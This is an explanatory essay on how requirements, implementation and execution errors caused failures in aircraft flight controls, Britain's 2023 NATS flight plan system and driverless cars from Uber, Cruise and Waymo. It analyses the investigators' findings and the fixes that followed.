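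A long record of safe flying did little to reveal the gap either. By the end of 2009, A330s and A340s had flown more than 28 million hours, and Qantas 72 was the only flight on which bad data from one unit had moved the elevators. That is fewer than 3.6 such events per 100 million hours, though a rate based on one event is very uncertain. European guidance allowed up to 10 per 100 million hours for a hazardous failure, so the aircraft met the official standard, but the rate was about 36 times Airbus's own target. The gap had been present in every one of these aircraft since the type entered service, and only a rare pattern of data exposed it.

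### A data fault and a gap in the requirements

The spikes were an execution error. They were not dangerous by themselves, and the flight computers filtered out almost all of them on Qantas 72. The same unit had probably produced similar spikes on the same aircraft on 12 September 2006. That crew received false warnings for half an hour, but the flight controls were unaffected.

The gap in the algorithm was a requirements error. Separate teams had written the software for each computer's two channels from the same specification. This is a good defence against coding mistakes, since two teams are unlikely to make the same one, but it offers no protection when the specification calls for an unchecked value after 1.2 seconds, because both teams will program it.

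Airbus had required acceptable behaviour if one of the three values kept rising or falling, but it had no requirement about repeated spikes. The ATSB agreed that the requirements looked incomplete but doubted that this was a useful way to describe the problem. A broader requirement to withstand any failure of a single unit might have changed nothing, because Airbus already believed that the algorithm did this. Nobody would have written a requirement about repeated spikes without first knowing that they were a problem. The ATSB preferred to call the problem a weakness in the safety assessment.

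This objection is about the remedy. The requirement was still incomplete, but telling engineers to write complete requirements would not have helped them. They needed a better way to search for inputs nobody had seen yet, which is a task for validation.

Airbus first dealt with the problem through a procedure for pilots. On 15 October 2008, eight days after the accident, it told A330 crews to switch off a unit that showed the associated fault message. When a different unit on another Qantas A330 began sending spikes on 27 December, the crew switched off its air data after 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not pitch down. The crew of flight 72 had received no such instruction and no message that the air data were faulty.

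Airbus then redesigned the algorithm again. The new version has no holding period, and it rejects a unit whose angle-of-attack readings repeatedly jump. Airbus also checked how the computers handled other measurements and found some smaller weaknesses, which mattered only if one of the three units was already out of use.

### What set off the spikes

Unit 1's processor had been attaching the label of one measurement to the value of another. The unit checked whether its values were plausible before this step, not after it. A later check would still have passed most of the spikes, because they were within the allowed range. The unit worked normally after a restart.

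The ATSB never found out what triggered the fault, which is known to have occurred only three times in 128 million hours of operation. All three occurrences were off the coast of Western Australia, which drew public attention to a naval radio station in the area. But the station's signals were several orders of magnitude weaker at the aircraft's position than those the unit had withstood in tests. The investigators also considered a software bug, vibration, temperature and interference from other equipment unlikely.

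The investigators could neither confirm nor rule out that a particle from the atmosphere had struck a chip. Two of the three events involved the same unit, which would be a strange coincidence if particles struck units at random and all units were equally sensitive. However, sensitivity could differ by a factor of ten between batches of chips from that period.

### When a particle flips a bit

High-energy particles from space hit the upper atmosphere and produce other particles, including neutrons. Neutrons have no electric charge, so an aircraft's skin does little to stop them. If one hits an atomic nucleus inside a chip, the collision can release enough charge to change a stored 0 to a 1, or a 1 to a 0. Engineers call this a *single event upset*. The chip is normally undamaged, and the wrong value disappears when the computer overwrites it or restarts.

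The effect of a bit flip depends on which bit changes. A computer can store the number 1 in binary as 0001. If a particle flips the leftmost bit, the number becomes 1001, which is 9. If it flips the rightmost bit, the number becomes 0. If the number were an elevator angle in degrees, the change to 9 could throw people out of their seats, while passengers would hardly notice the change to 0.

At 40,000 feet, an aircraft is exposed to about 300 times as many neutrons as at ground level. Very rarely, solar flares can multiply that exposure by up to 300 near the poles. The ATSB adjusted results from 1990s studies to the amount of memory in the Qantas unit, and these suggested between one upset per 100 flight hours and one per 10,000. At one per 1,000 hours, an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year would have about three upsets a year.

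Most of these upsets go unnoticed. The computer may overwrite the corrupted value before using it, or another system may filter it out. If a crew reports a problem, mechanics usually find nothing wrong on the ground. Daniels, who has developed and checked safety-critical software for nearly 45 years, also suspects that upsets are quite common at cruising altitude (*Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, 2026).

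### Error correction, voting and triple copies

*Error-correcting memory* stores extra bits that the computer calculates from the data. The simplest kind is a parity bit, which makes the total number of ones even. The data 1011 contain three ones, so the parity bit is 1. If one bit later flips, the number of ones becomes odd, so the computer can detect the error but can't tell which bit flipped. Error-correcting memory makes several such checks on overlapping groups of bits. The combination of checks that fail identifies the flipped bit, and the computer flips it back.

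Daniels points out that error correction does not protect the small stores of data inside the processor. About one per cent of particle effects also change more than one bit, and simple schemes may detect these errors but be unable to correct them. Units built after 2002 had error correction in their processor modules, but the two Qantas units that sent spikes did not.

*Voting* protects the result of a calculation, so it can also deal with upsets inside the processor. Suppose three channels each calculate that the elevators should move 1 degree, and a particle changes one channel's answer from 1 (binary 0001) to 9 (binary 1001). A majority voter passes on 1, whereas an average would give about 3.7. With only two channels, the answers would be 1 and 9 and there would be no majority, the same difficulty as with the MAX's two sensors.

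Voting also makes a wrong output much less likely. Suppose each of three channels has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving a wrong answer in a given hour, and the channels fail independently. The chance that at least two are wrong in that hour is then about three in a million (3 × 0.001²).

Voting depends on the channels failing independently. If all three receive the same wrong input, they may all output 9, and the voter will detect no disagreement. Identical programs can also share a mistake. Both happened on Qantas 72, where all the primary computers received the same spikes and handled them the same way.

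Software can also protect important values by storing three copies of each. Daniels helped write the landing gear software for the Airbus A380 in the early 2000s, and his team did this for each critical value, reversing every bit in one copy. The number 1 would be stored as 0001, 0001 and 1110. If the first copy changes to 1001, the program reverses the third to get 0001, which matches the second, and then repairs the first. The method works within a single computer, but it protects only the values that the developers have identified as critical.

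### JetBlue flight 1230

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 was flying from Cancún to Newark in smooth air at 35,000 feet when its nose dropped without a command from the crew. The aircraft lost about 100 feet. Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

The pitch-down lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a short notice based on information from the American authorities. It probably occurred while one elevator and aileron computer (ELAC) was taking over from another. ELACs control the elevators and the ailerons, the wing surfaces that make an aircraft roll. JetBlue blamed ELAC 2 in a report to the FAA and replaced the computer, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*.

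On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation "may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". In a message to airlines, which AeroInside quotes, it said that one type of ELAC, the ELAC B, was vulnerable to solar flares when running software version L104. In the worst case, the elevators could move so far that the aircraft exceeded its structural limits, which is why a loss of 100 feet led to such a drastic response.

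The European and American regulators issued emergency directives on the same day. The European directive required airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight, except that an aircraft could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where mechanics could do the work. Airlines had to return to an earlier software version, L103+. According to FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*, about 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, and fewer than 100 still needed the change at the time of the report.

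### Stated findings and guesses

Airbus has said that radiation can corrupt critical data on these aircraft and that L104 is vulnerable to it. Airbus did not claim in its public statement to have shown that a particle hit this computer on 30 October, which would be hard to prove because a flipped bit often leaves no trace.

The NTSB, which leads the investigation, has been more cautious. In its account, republished as *Gulf Of America, GM* on the independent site NTSB Reports, it does not mention radiation. It reports only that a preliminary Airbus assessment raised a concern about the ELAC's software design as a possible contributing factor. The site still lists the investigation as ongoing, and the board has not yet named a cause.

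Particles hit a computer's hardware, but a software update could still make the computer more vulnerable to them. Daniels suspects that L104 introduced a new function that the other channels did not cross-check, and that the software had too little protection of its own, such as triple copies of critical values. He calls this a guess, because Airbus had released no further information.

Regulators accepted a return to the older software as a remedy, which fits his guess. The weakness presumably lies in something that L104 changed, but the remedy does not show what that was. L104 could, for instance, have moved a critical value to a part of the computer without error correction, which would have had a similar effect.

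If Airbus is right about radiation, the flipped bit was an execution error, and a flaw in L104 let that error affect the elevators. Nobody outside the investigation can yet say what kind of flaw this was. It was a requirements error if nobody had asked for enough protection, or an implementation error if the programmers left out protection that the requirements called for.

The hazard was well known. In 2011 the ATSB complained that no certification requirements specifically addressed particle effects and that formal guidance had only recently appeared. Daniels notes that both regulators have since published guidance, and he finds it surprising that L104 led to an upset so soon after its release. Engineers can test for the problem by bombarding a computer with particles while it runs its normal software. But a computer may have millions of memory locations, and a practical test will hit only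 some of them when a flipped bit would matter.

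## The 2023 failure of Britain's flight plan system

The British air traffic system that failed on 28 August 2023 had received a valid flight plan, whereas MCAS and the A330's flight computers acted on wrong data. The system derived an impossible route from the plan, detected that the route was impossible and stopped. Its backup did the same, and the whole sequence took less than 20 seconds. NATS, the company that controls en-route air traffic over the UK, then had to enter flight plans by hand for almost six hours on a bank holiday Monday.

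The failure caused no reported safety incidents but disrupted the journeys of more than 700,000 people, according to the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024). The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), Britain's aviation regulator, appointed the independent panel that wrote it.

### Finding the British part of a route

An airline that wants to fly through controlled airspace files a flight plan giving the aircraft's type, speed and route. The route consists of waypoints, which are named points on the map, and airways, which are named paths between them. Controllers need the part of the route that crosses their own airspace. A person could find it by tracing the route on a chart and noting where it crosses the airspace's border.

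NATS staff did most of this work by hand in the late 1990s, and software took over much of it in 2004. The version that failed, Flight Plan Reception Suite Automated – Replacement (FPRSA-R), entered service in 2018. NATS bought it from Comsoft, a company owned by Frequentis.

A filed plan need not name every waypoint, which makes the task harder for a program. If the aircraft follows an airway, the plan may give just the airway and the points where the aircraft joins and leaves it, and the border may lie between those points. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans in Europe, therefore adds a longer list of waypoints before it forwards the plan.

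FPRSA-R searches the long list for the points where the aircraft enters and leaves UK airspace. It then looks for the same two points in the filed plan, so that it can extract the UK part and send it to the older system that supplies controllers with flight data. If the filed plan does not name the exit point, FPRSA-R tries each waypoint beyond the border in turn until it finds one that the plan names.

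### Two waypoints called DVL

The plan that caused the trouble was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly. It reached FPRSA-R at 08:32, four hours before the aircraft was due to enter UK airspace at a waypoint called APSOV. The exit point, SITET, lay on an airway to France, so the filed plan did not name it. FPRSA-R went down the long list:

| Waypoint | Position | In the filed plan? | Result |
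|---|---|---|---|
| SITET | Exit from UK airspace | No | Rejected |
| ETRAT | Next point after the exit | No | Rejected |
| DVL | Deauville, France | No, but another DVL was | Accepted by mistake |
| LGL | Further into France | Yes | Never tried |

DVL is the code for both Deauville and Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which are about 4,000 nautical miles apart. The flight was due to cross both, but the filed plan named only Devil's Lake. NATS (2023) explains in its preliminary report that FPRSA-R looked for the exit point by searching the filed plan backwards from the end. It should have stopped looking for DVL at APSOV, because an aircraft can't leave UK airspace before entering it. Instead it continued back to Devil's Lake, which, according to the plan's timings, the aircraft would cross almost six hours before entering UK airspace.

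If FPRSA-R had rejected DVL, the next waypoint on the list, LGL, would have worked because it was in the filed plan and in the right place.

More than 3,000 waypoints around the world share a code with another waypoint. International standards reduce the risk of confusion by keeping duplicates far apart. Pilots and controllers know roughly where the aircraft is, so they are unlikely to confuse a waypoint in North Dakota with one in Normandy, but a program that compares only the letters cannot tell the two apart.

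In its final investigation report, NATS lists six conditions that had to coincide, and calls the combination extremely rare. For instance, the duplicates had to lie on opposite sides of the UK, and one had to be close to the exit point. The combination had not occurred in the more than 15 million plans that FPRSA-R had processed in almost five years. But at that volume, a problem that affects one plan in 15 million would occur about once every five years, which is not rare for a system on which a whole country's air traffic depends.

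### A backup with the same program

When FPRSA-R found the impossible route, it raised a critical exception, an error after which a program cannot continue. It disconnected itself from the controllers' system and went into maintenance mode. The backup took over at once, received the same plan and failed in the same way.

The backup was in a separate room, with its own power supply and data feed. These precautions protect against a power cut or a broken computer. But both computers used the same type of hardware and ran the same software, so one unusual flight plan could stop both. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which one cause disables several supposedly separate channels or copies at once.

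A backup, like voting, depends on the computers failing independently. A flight plan that stops one computer will also stop an identical one, so the pair handles such plans no more reliably than a single computer.

Separately written software had not helped on Qantas 72 because the specification itself was flawed. At NATS, the programmers had left out a step that the customer had described. A second team might have included it, although experiments show that separate teams sometimes make mistakes that coincide. NATS told the panel that writing, integrating and approving a second program would cost too much. It uses different programs for its most safety-critical systems, such as radio and radar, but neither NATS nor Frequentis Comsoft knew of any air traffic provider that did so for flight plans.

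A much simpler precaution would have been to avoid giving the backup a plan that had just stopped the primary computer. Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have included it.

### The plan that kept coming back

Flight plans reach FPRSA-R through a message switch, which keeps each message in a queue until FPRSA-R confirms processing it. FPRSA-R had stopped before confirming the Los Angeles plan, so whenever engineers restarted and reconnected it, the switch sent the plan again and FPRSA-R stopped again.

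Staff had set up a second queue to hold back new messages and believed that no data were reaching FPRSA-R, so they ruled out a single bad flight plan as the cause and looked for a more complicated fault. Restarting had cleared the fault in the unit on Qantas 72, but it could not help here, because the system would process the same input again and fail in the same way.

The engineers on duty first restarted the software at 08:59 and phoned a specialist at 09:06. He was on call at home because it was a public holiday. When attempts to fix the fault remotely failed, he drove to the control centre at Swanwick in Hampshire, where he arrived at 11:47 after traffic delayed him. NATS contacted its own design expert six minutes later and Frequentis Comsoft at 12:39, more than four hours after the failure. Frequentis Comsoft had made both the switch and FPRSA-R and knew how they worked together, and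 by 12:58 it had told NATS how to isolate the message. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, after tests and a further delay caused partly by a password problem.

### Why four hours of data were not enough

Controllers still had information at first, because their system always holds flight data for the next four hours. But these data go out of date as aircraft change speed, height or route, and without FPRSA-R, staff had to type in every change as well as every new plan.

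Swanwick had seven terminals for entering flight plans by hand, which together could handle about 60 plans an hour. FPRSA-R typically processed 800 in a busy hour. Typing in four busy hours' worth, about 3,200, would have taken more than 53 hours. Once FPRSA-R was working again, it processed the next four hours of plans in about nine minutes.

NATS sees little benefit in a larger store, because it would mostly hold more data that needed correcting. It estimates that manual input can keep up for only about two hours, however much data the system holds. Restrictions also have to begin well before the store runs out, because many aircraft are already in the air hours before they reach the UK.

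The first limit, 360 flights an hour across UK airspace, took effect at 11:00. NATS cut it to 60 from 12:30, two minutes before the stored data ran out, and to 30 from 13:00. Staff exempted another 365 flights that they judged they could handle safely. The last restrictions ended at 18:03, about three and a half hours after the repair.

### Implementation error or missing requirement

The search ended in North Dakota because of an implementation error. NATS had given Comsoft a guide to translating routes, and Frequentis Comsoft acknowledged that the guide covered duplicate waypoints. The code turned out to be more complex than expected, and the programmers missed the condition for duplicates.

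NATS had not turned every step in the guide into a formal requirement. The formal requirement was only that FPRSA-R should work out the UK part of a route from its entry and exit points. A tester relying on it would have found nothing about duplicates. But FPRSA-R failed to meet even this general requirement, because it could not work out the UK part of a valid plan. The label therefore applies whether the guide or the formal requirement is used as the standard. The plan complied with international rules, so the input was not at fault.

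NATS and Frequentis Comsoft argued that nobody could reasonably have found the problem before the system went into service. This is fair if they meant testing with large numbers of ordinary plans. When the manufacturer rewrote much of the software in 2021, it tested more than 400,000 plans. If one plan in 15 million triggers the fault, a test of that size has less than a 3 per cent chance of including one (400,000 ÷ 15,000,000).

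It is less convincing as a defence of verification in general. Nobody had thought of two spikes 1.2 seconds apart on the A330, whereas NATS already had a guide that explained how to deal with duplicates. A reviewer could have compared the code with the guide step by step, and a tester could have built a flight plan for each condition. The 2021 tests did include other combinations of duplicate waypoints, so the testers knew about the general problem but missed this version of it. The panel had expected the manufacturer to test this logic and NATS to confirm that it worked.

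The failure also involved a requirements error, which became clearer in June 2024 when a NATS engineer ran the original 2018 software in a simulator with the flight plan that had caused the failure. That version made the same wrong search, but a separate check detected that the result was invalid. The software then sent the plan to staff for manual processing and carried on with the others. The 2021 rewrite had removed this check, which NATS had never known existed.

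The 2018 software could reject a single impossible plan, but NATS had not known to require this. A formal requirement would have given testers a reason to check that the new version could still do it. The discovery also makes the record of 15 million plans less reassuring, since the version that failed had been in use for less than three years.

The implementation error produced one impossible route, and the requirements error allowed that route to stop the whole system. Adding the missing requirement matters more for the future than fixing the code, because it would also limit the damage from other coding mistakes, including undiscovered ones.

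### Stopping everything or rejecting one plan

Controllers use flight data to identify aircraft and predict conflicts between them, so a wrong route could be dangerous. NATS explained in its *Air Traffic Control system update* (2023) that both computers had suspended processing to keep incorrect safety-related information from controllers. This worked, but FPRSA-R had already detected that the route was wrong, so it could have set that plan aside and continued with the next one.

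NATS told the panel that this was impractical for two reasons. The error had interrupted the checks that would normally remove a plan from the queue, so the software could not send the plan to staff. The software also could not determine whether the problem affected one plan or many. Frequentis Comsoft added that messages must stay in order, because a later message may change an earlier one and cannot be understood without it.

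The simulator test undermined the first reason, since the 2018 version had been able to send the plan to staff. The uncertainty about other plans is a more serious concern, but the system could set aside the first impossible plan, continue, and stop only if several more followed within a few minutes. It must also keep messages in order, which it could do by holding back later messages about the same flight and letting the rest through.

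NATS's automatic systems already rejected a small number of plans, which staff corrected at terminals installed for that purpose. The seven terminals could handle 60 plans an hour in total, so one plan took about seven minutes, and the aircraft from Los Angeles was still four hours away.

On 28 August, the day the system stopped, 5,592 flights operated in UK airspace, compared with a forecast of 7,536. Airlines probably cancelled more than 1,500 flights that day, and another 575 left an average of nearly two hours late. The CAA estimates that about 300,000 passengers had their flights cancelled, 95,000 were delayed by more than three hours and at least 300,000 had shorter delays. Some waited until the end of the week to get home. One disabled passenger, stranded in Portugal without the wheelchair she had booked, had not fully recovered months later.

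The panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million, or £15 million to £20 million for each of the five years FPRSA-R had been in service. NATS estimated that enough extra staff to type in 80 per cent of the normal load would cost £10.75 million a year. Manual cover looks less extravagant by that comparison, but a rate based on one failure is a weak guide, and NATS also expected typing on that scale to introduce dangerous errors. Enabling the system to set aside a single plan it could not process would avoid most of this expense.

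Stopping is a good response when people can do without the function for a while, as with the redesigned MCAS. But at 800 plans an hour, FPRSA-R must process a new plan every four and a half seconds. When it stops, information on every other flight starts to go out of date, and safety then depends on keeping aircraft on the ground.

A week after the failure, NATS conceded that removing the one flight plan message would have been better, but said there was no certainty that the software could do so safely. The panel discussed this with NATS at length and still concluded that the design should have isolated the plan.

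### Repairs and recommendations

NATS first added filters to the message switch to catch similar plans and wrote instructions for a quick recovery. On 19 September 2023 it installed a permanent fix that stops the search from going back past the entry point. It also began to revise its training and rules on when to call the manufacturer.

The correction removes one way of producing an impossible route, but the panel's interim report warned that a different set of factors "could create a similar scenario", as quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *UK ATC outage last year was worsened by poor communication, report finds*. After the simulator test, the CAA committed to working with NATS to ensure that FPRSA-R could keep running when it encountered errors nobody had specified, a requirement that had been missing.

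The panel made more than 30 recommendations. It asked NATS to review how it checks suppliers' software, explain which of its systems use different programs as backups, and have suitably skilled engineers on site at busy times. It also recommended earlier warnings to airlines, regular rehearsals of major failures and stronger protection for passengers. NATS saw less need to change its software methods, and after its own investigation recommended only that it keep using its existing process for writing design requirements.

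The CAA published the final report in November 2024, after allowing time to brief a new government. Its announcement, *Aviation regulator publishes independent review into August 2023 NATS flight planning system*, included a promise of reforms "when we can". In June 2026, the CAA's web page *NATS August 2023 failure review* listed nothing newer than the final report and the papers published with it, so it did not show which recommendations NATS, the CAA and the government had carried out.

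NATS plans to replace both FPRSA-R and the older system behind it in 2030, 15 years later than an earlier target. The panel understood that the staff who know the current systems well will have retired by then.

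## Driverless cars in situations their rules did not cover

When Britain's flight plan system stopped, controllers could keep aircraft on the ground while engineers looked for the fault. A driverless car may have only a second or two to decide, and both stopping and moving can be dangerous. In 2018 an Uber test car failed to brake for a woman crossing a road. In 2023 a car from the General Motors subsidiary Cruise stopped after hitting a pedestrian, then drove on with her underneath. In 2025 and 2026, Waymo cars stopped for school buses, then passed them while the buses' stop signals were still on.

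### From sensors to steering

A driverless car repeats four steps many times a second. It detects objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classifies each object, for instance as a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, predicts where the object will go, and plans its own path and speed. In the scheme of Parasuraman and colleagues, detecting counts as acquiring information, classifying and predicting as analysis, and planning as choosing an action.

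Trained models handle much of the early processing, because nobody can write a rule that picks out every pedestrian in a camera image. Written rules are more common in later steps, where they determine things like how hard the car may brake and what it does after a collision. Rules can also connect the steps. For example, Uber's software gave each object a likely goal based on its class, so it generally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would follow that lane.

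Each step uses the output of the one before, so an early mistake affects the later steps. If the software classifies a pedestrian as a vehicle, it will apply a sound rule about vehicles and predict that she will travel along the lane. The planning step then runs on bad input, although the fault lies inside the car. As with the wrong pressure setting near Paris, the type of error depends on where the investigator draws the system's boundary.

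### Nine readings of one pedestrian

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An Uber test car, a modified Volvo with an operator in the driver's seat, was approaching at about 45 mph. It hit her at 39 mph and she died.

The car's sensors had first detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, from about 350 feet away, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software then kept changing its classification:

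| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
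| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions, and a single position gives no direction of travel. At an illustrative walking speed of 4 feet per second, a person covers 16 feet in four seconds, more than the width of a typical lane. A record of those positions would show the woman heading across the road. Without it, the software relied on her latest position and its assumptions about the class it had assigned her.

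Uber's software also did not assign pedestrians away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It could have used her measured movement to predict that she would cross, but only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

### One second without braking

With 1.5 seconds left, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds she was fully in the car's path and there was no longer room, so the software detected an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation requiring braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 times the acceleration of gravity) or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed.

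In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the danger remained, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this could prevent the collision altogether. If it could not, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

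Uber had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 73 feet from the woman. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds, ignoring any lag in the brakes, shows that braking immediately at 0.71 g would have reduced the impact speed to under 20 mph.

But Uber limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach 0.71 g (7 m/s² ÷ 5 m/s³), longer than it had left. If Uber had removed the delay but kept this limit, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Recognising her path a few seconds earlier would have helped far more.

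The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, a separately designed backup of the kind that NATS lacked. Uber switched it off during automated driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

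### The operator and the missing requirement

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked back at the road only about a second before impact. An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The board also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators. People who monitor a machine that usually works tend to stop paying attention, and Uber had done too little to counter this. A few months before the crash, the company had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Like Boeing, it relied on a person to respond quickly when the automation failed.

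The evidence mainly supports a requirements error. The car reported no sensor or system failures, and its software followed its design when it dropped the earlier positions and delayed braking. The software's requirements left out people crossing away from crosswalks, a situation much easier to foresee than the two spikes on the A330. Uber trained its operators to watch for such people, and some operators told investigators that they had met them during tests. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

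The wrong classifications are harder to categorise. If Uber required the model to recognise pedestrians, its failure to recognise this one was an implementation error. But any classifier will sometimes be wrong, and the rest of the design should allow for that. Uber's system discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions, which turned an uncertain classification into a wrong prediction.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions and to consider that a pedestrian might cross anywhere. It removed the one-second delay, raised the limit on how quickly braking could build up and left Volvo's emergency braking on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The simulation is good evidence that Uber fixed this problem, but it could only test a situation Uber already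 knew about.

### Cruise: a sensible rule and a wrong reading

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman in San Francisco was crossing against a red pedestrian signal. She walked through the lane of a Cruise car with nobody inside, then stopped in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A Nissan in that lane hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Nissan's driver fled.

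Cruise (2024) released a law firm's investigation of the accident, with a partly redacted technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. The Cruise car hit the woman at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

After a collision, the software could stop the car where it was or move it to the outermost lane first. Engineers call a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash a *minimal risk condition*. Moving over makes sense after a minor side impact, because a car stopped in traffic may cause another crash. The software wrongly classified this collision as a side impact, so it tried to pull over.

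Exponent traced the mistake to an inaccurate estimate of the woman's position. Koopman (2024) explains in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car's own body hid much of the area around her from its lidar.

The car was already in the outermost lane, where the pull-over rule allowed it to stop. But its digital map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not recognise the position as a permitted place to stop. If the software had correctly identified either the impact or the lane, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

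The woman's body impeded one of the car's wheels. The software detected that this wheel was turning differently from the others and stopped the car 8.8 seconds after the impact. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. One of its cameras showed her lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them.

Cruise also had remote staff in Arizona, who connected to the car within five seconds. By then, the software was already pulling the car over without waiting for a person to assess the situation.

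### Whether the first impact was avoidable

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too. But it calculated that the car could have avoided her if it had started braking 0.78 seconds before impact, when she landed in its lane. The software did not send the command to brake until 0.25 seconds before impact.

Koopman argues that the car should have slowed much earlier. It sped up by 8 mph while the woman was walking through its lane, because a trained model predicted she would be gone before the car arrived. She did leave the lane in time, but California's rules require drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk or take other action to protect them.

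The software had also predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between them. It checked whether either path conflicted with the driverless car's, but not whether the two might collide with each other. This was a specification gap, since a crash in the next lane can easily put a person or a vehicle in front of the car.

### All three errors in one pull-over

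The mislabelled lane edge was an implementation error, because it was a fault in the car's map data. If "the system" means only the part of the software that decided to pull over, the misreading of the impact was an execution error, because that part applied a sound rule for side collisions to false information.

The requirements error was more important for the car as a whole. Cruise's rules allowed the car to move immediately after a collision without locating the object or person it had hit. Exponent acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

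According to Koopman, Exponent found no hardware or software failure. He describes the problems as *functional insufficiencies*, meaning that parts of the system worked as built but not well enough for the situation. He argues that the car should at least have needed approval from remote staff before it moved again. Requiring approval would leave some cars blocking traffic after minor knocks, and San Francisco officials had already complained about Cruise cars obstructing roads and emergency crews. But after a possible collision with a person, checking under the car is worth a short delay to traffic.

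California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October and accused the company of failing to disclose the dragging. The law firm found that Cruise staff had tried to show regulators the full video, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept some regulators from seeing it properly. It also found that the staff had not told regulators what happened after the first stop. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded after a collision.

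### Waymo cars that stopped for school buses, then left

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, and to remain stopped. Other states have similar rules. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, began an evaluation of Waymo's cars. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* cites a media report of a Waymo car passing a bus in Atlanta on 22 September.

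According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including public and school buses. This caused no trouble at stopped school buses until a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. The new software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out.

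Keeping out of a bus's way is normally sensible, but a bus loading children is not trying to move. As in the Cruise case, the software misread the situation and so applied a reasonable rule wrongly. A change to one part of the software had also exposed a weakness in another, as the 2021 rewrite did at NATS.

Waymo corrected the software so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority over moving out of the way. It updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, decided on a recall on 2 December and filed the report on 10 December. The company knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

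The correction suggests a requirements error, because the software needed an order of priority between two sensible rules. But if Waymo's requirements already gave priority to school buses, the August release departed from them, which would be an implementation error. Only someone with access to those requirements could tell which it was.

### Violations after the update

The Austin school district reported 19 incidents to NHTSA. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, five of them came after Waymo reassured the district about its software updates in a letter of 5 November. Waymo did not finish installing the correction until 17 November, so some of the five may have involved cars with the old software.

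That can't explain the violations in 2026. Education Week (2026) reported in January that Austin's buses were still recording violations after the recall. The district asked Waymo to stop operating when children were travelling to and from school. Koopman also concluded in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall had not fully solved the problem.

The August release was probably not the only cause. Waymo's engineers found the fault while investigating an increase in how often its cars passed school buses, which implies that some had done so before. Atlanta's schools count nine violations since May 2025, three months before the release, though Education Week does not date each one.

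On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it the wrong answer, according to preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car had no passengers and was travelling in the opposite direction to the bus. It had been the first vehicle to stop.

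The car then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The bus was flashing red lights and had extended two stop arms, but the car acted on the answer and drove past. Nobody was hurt.

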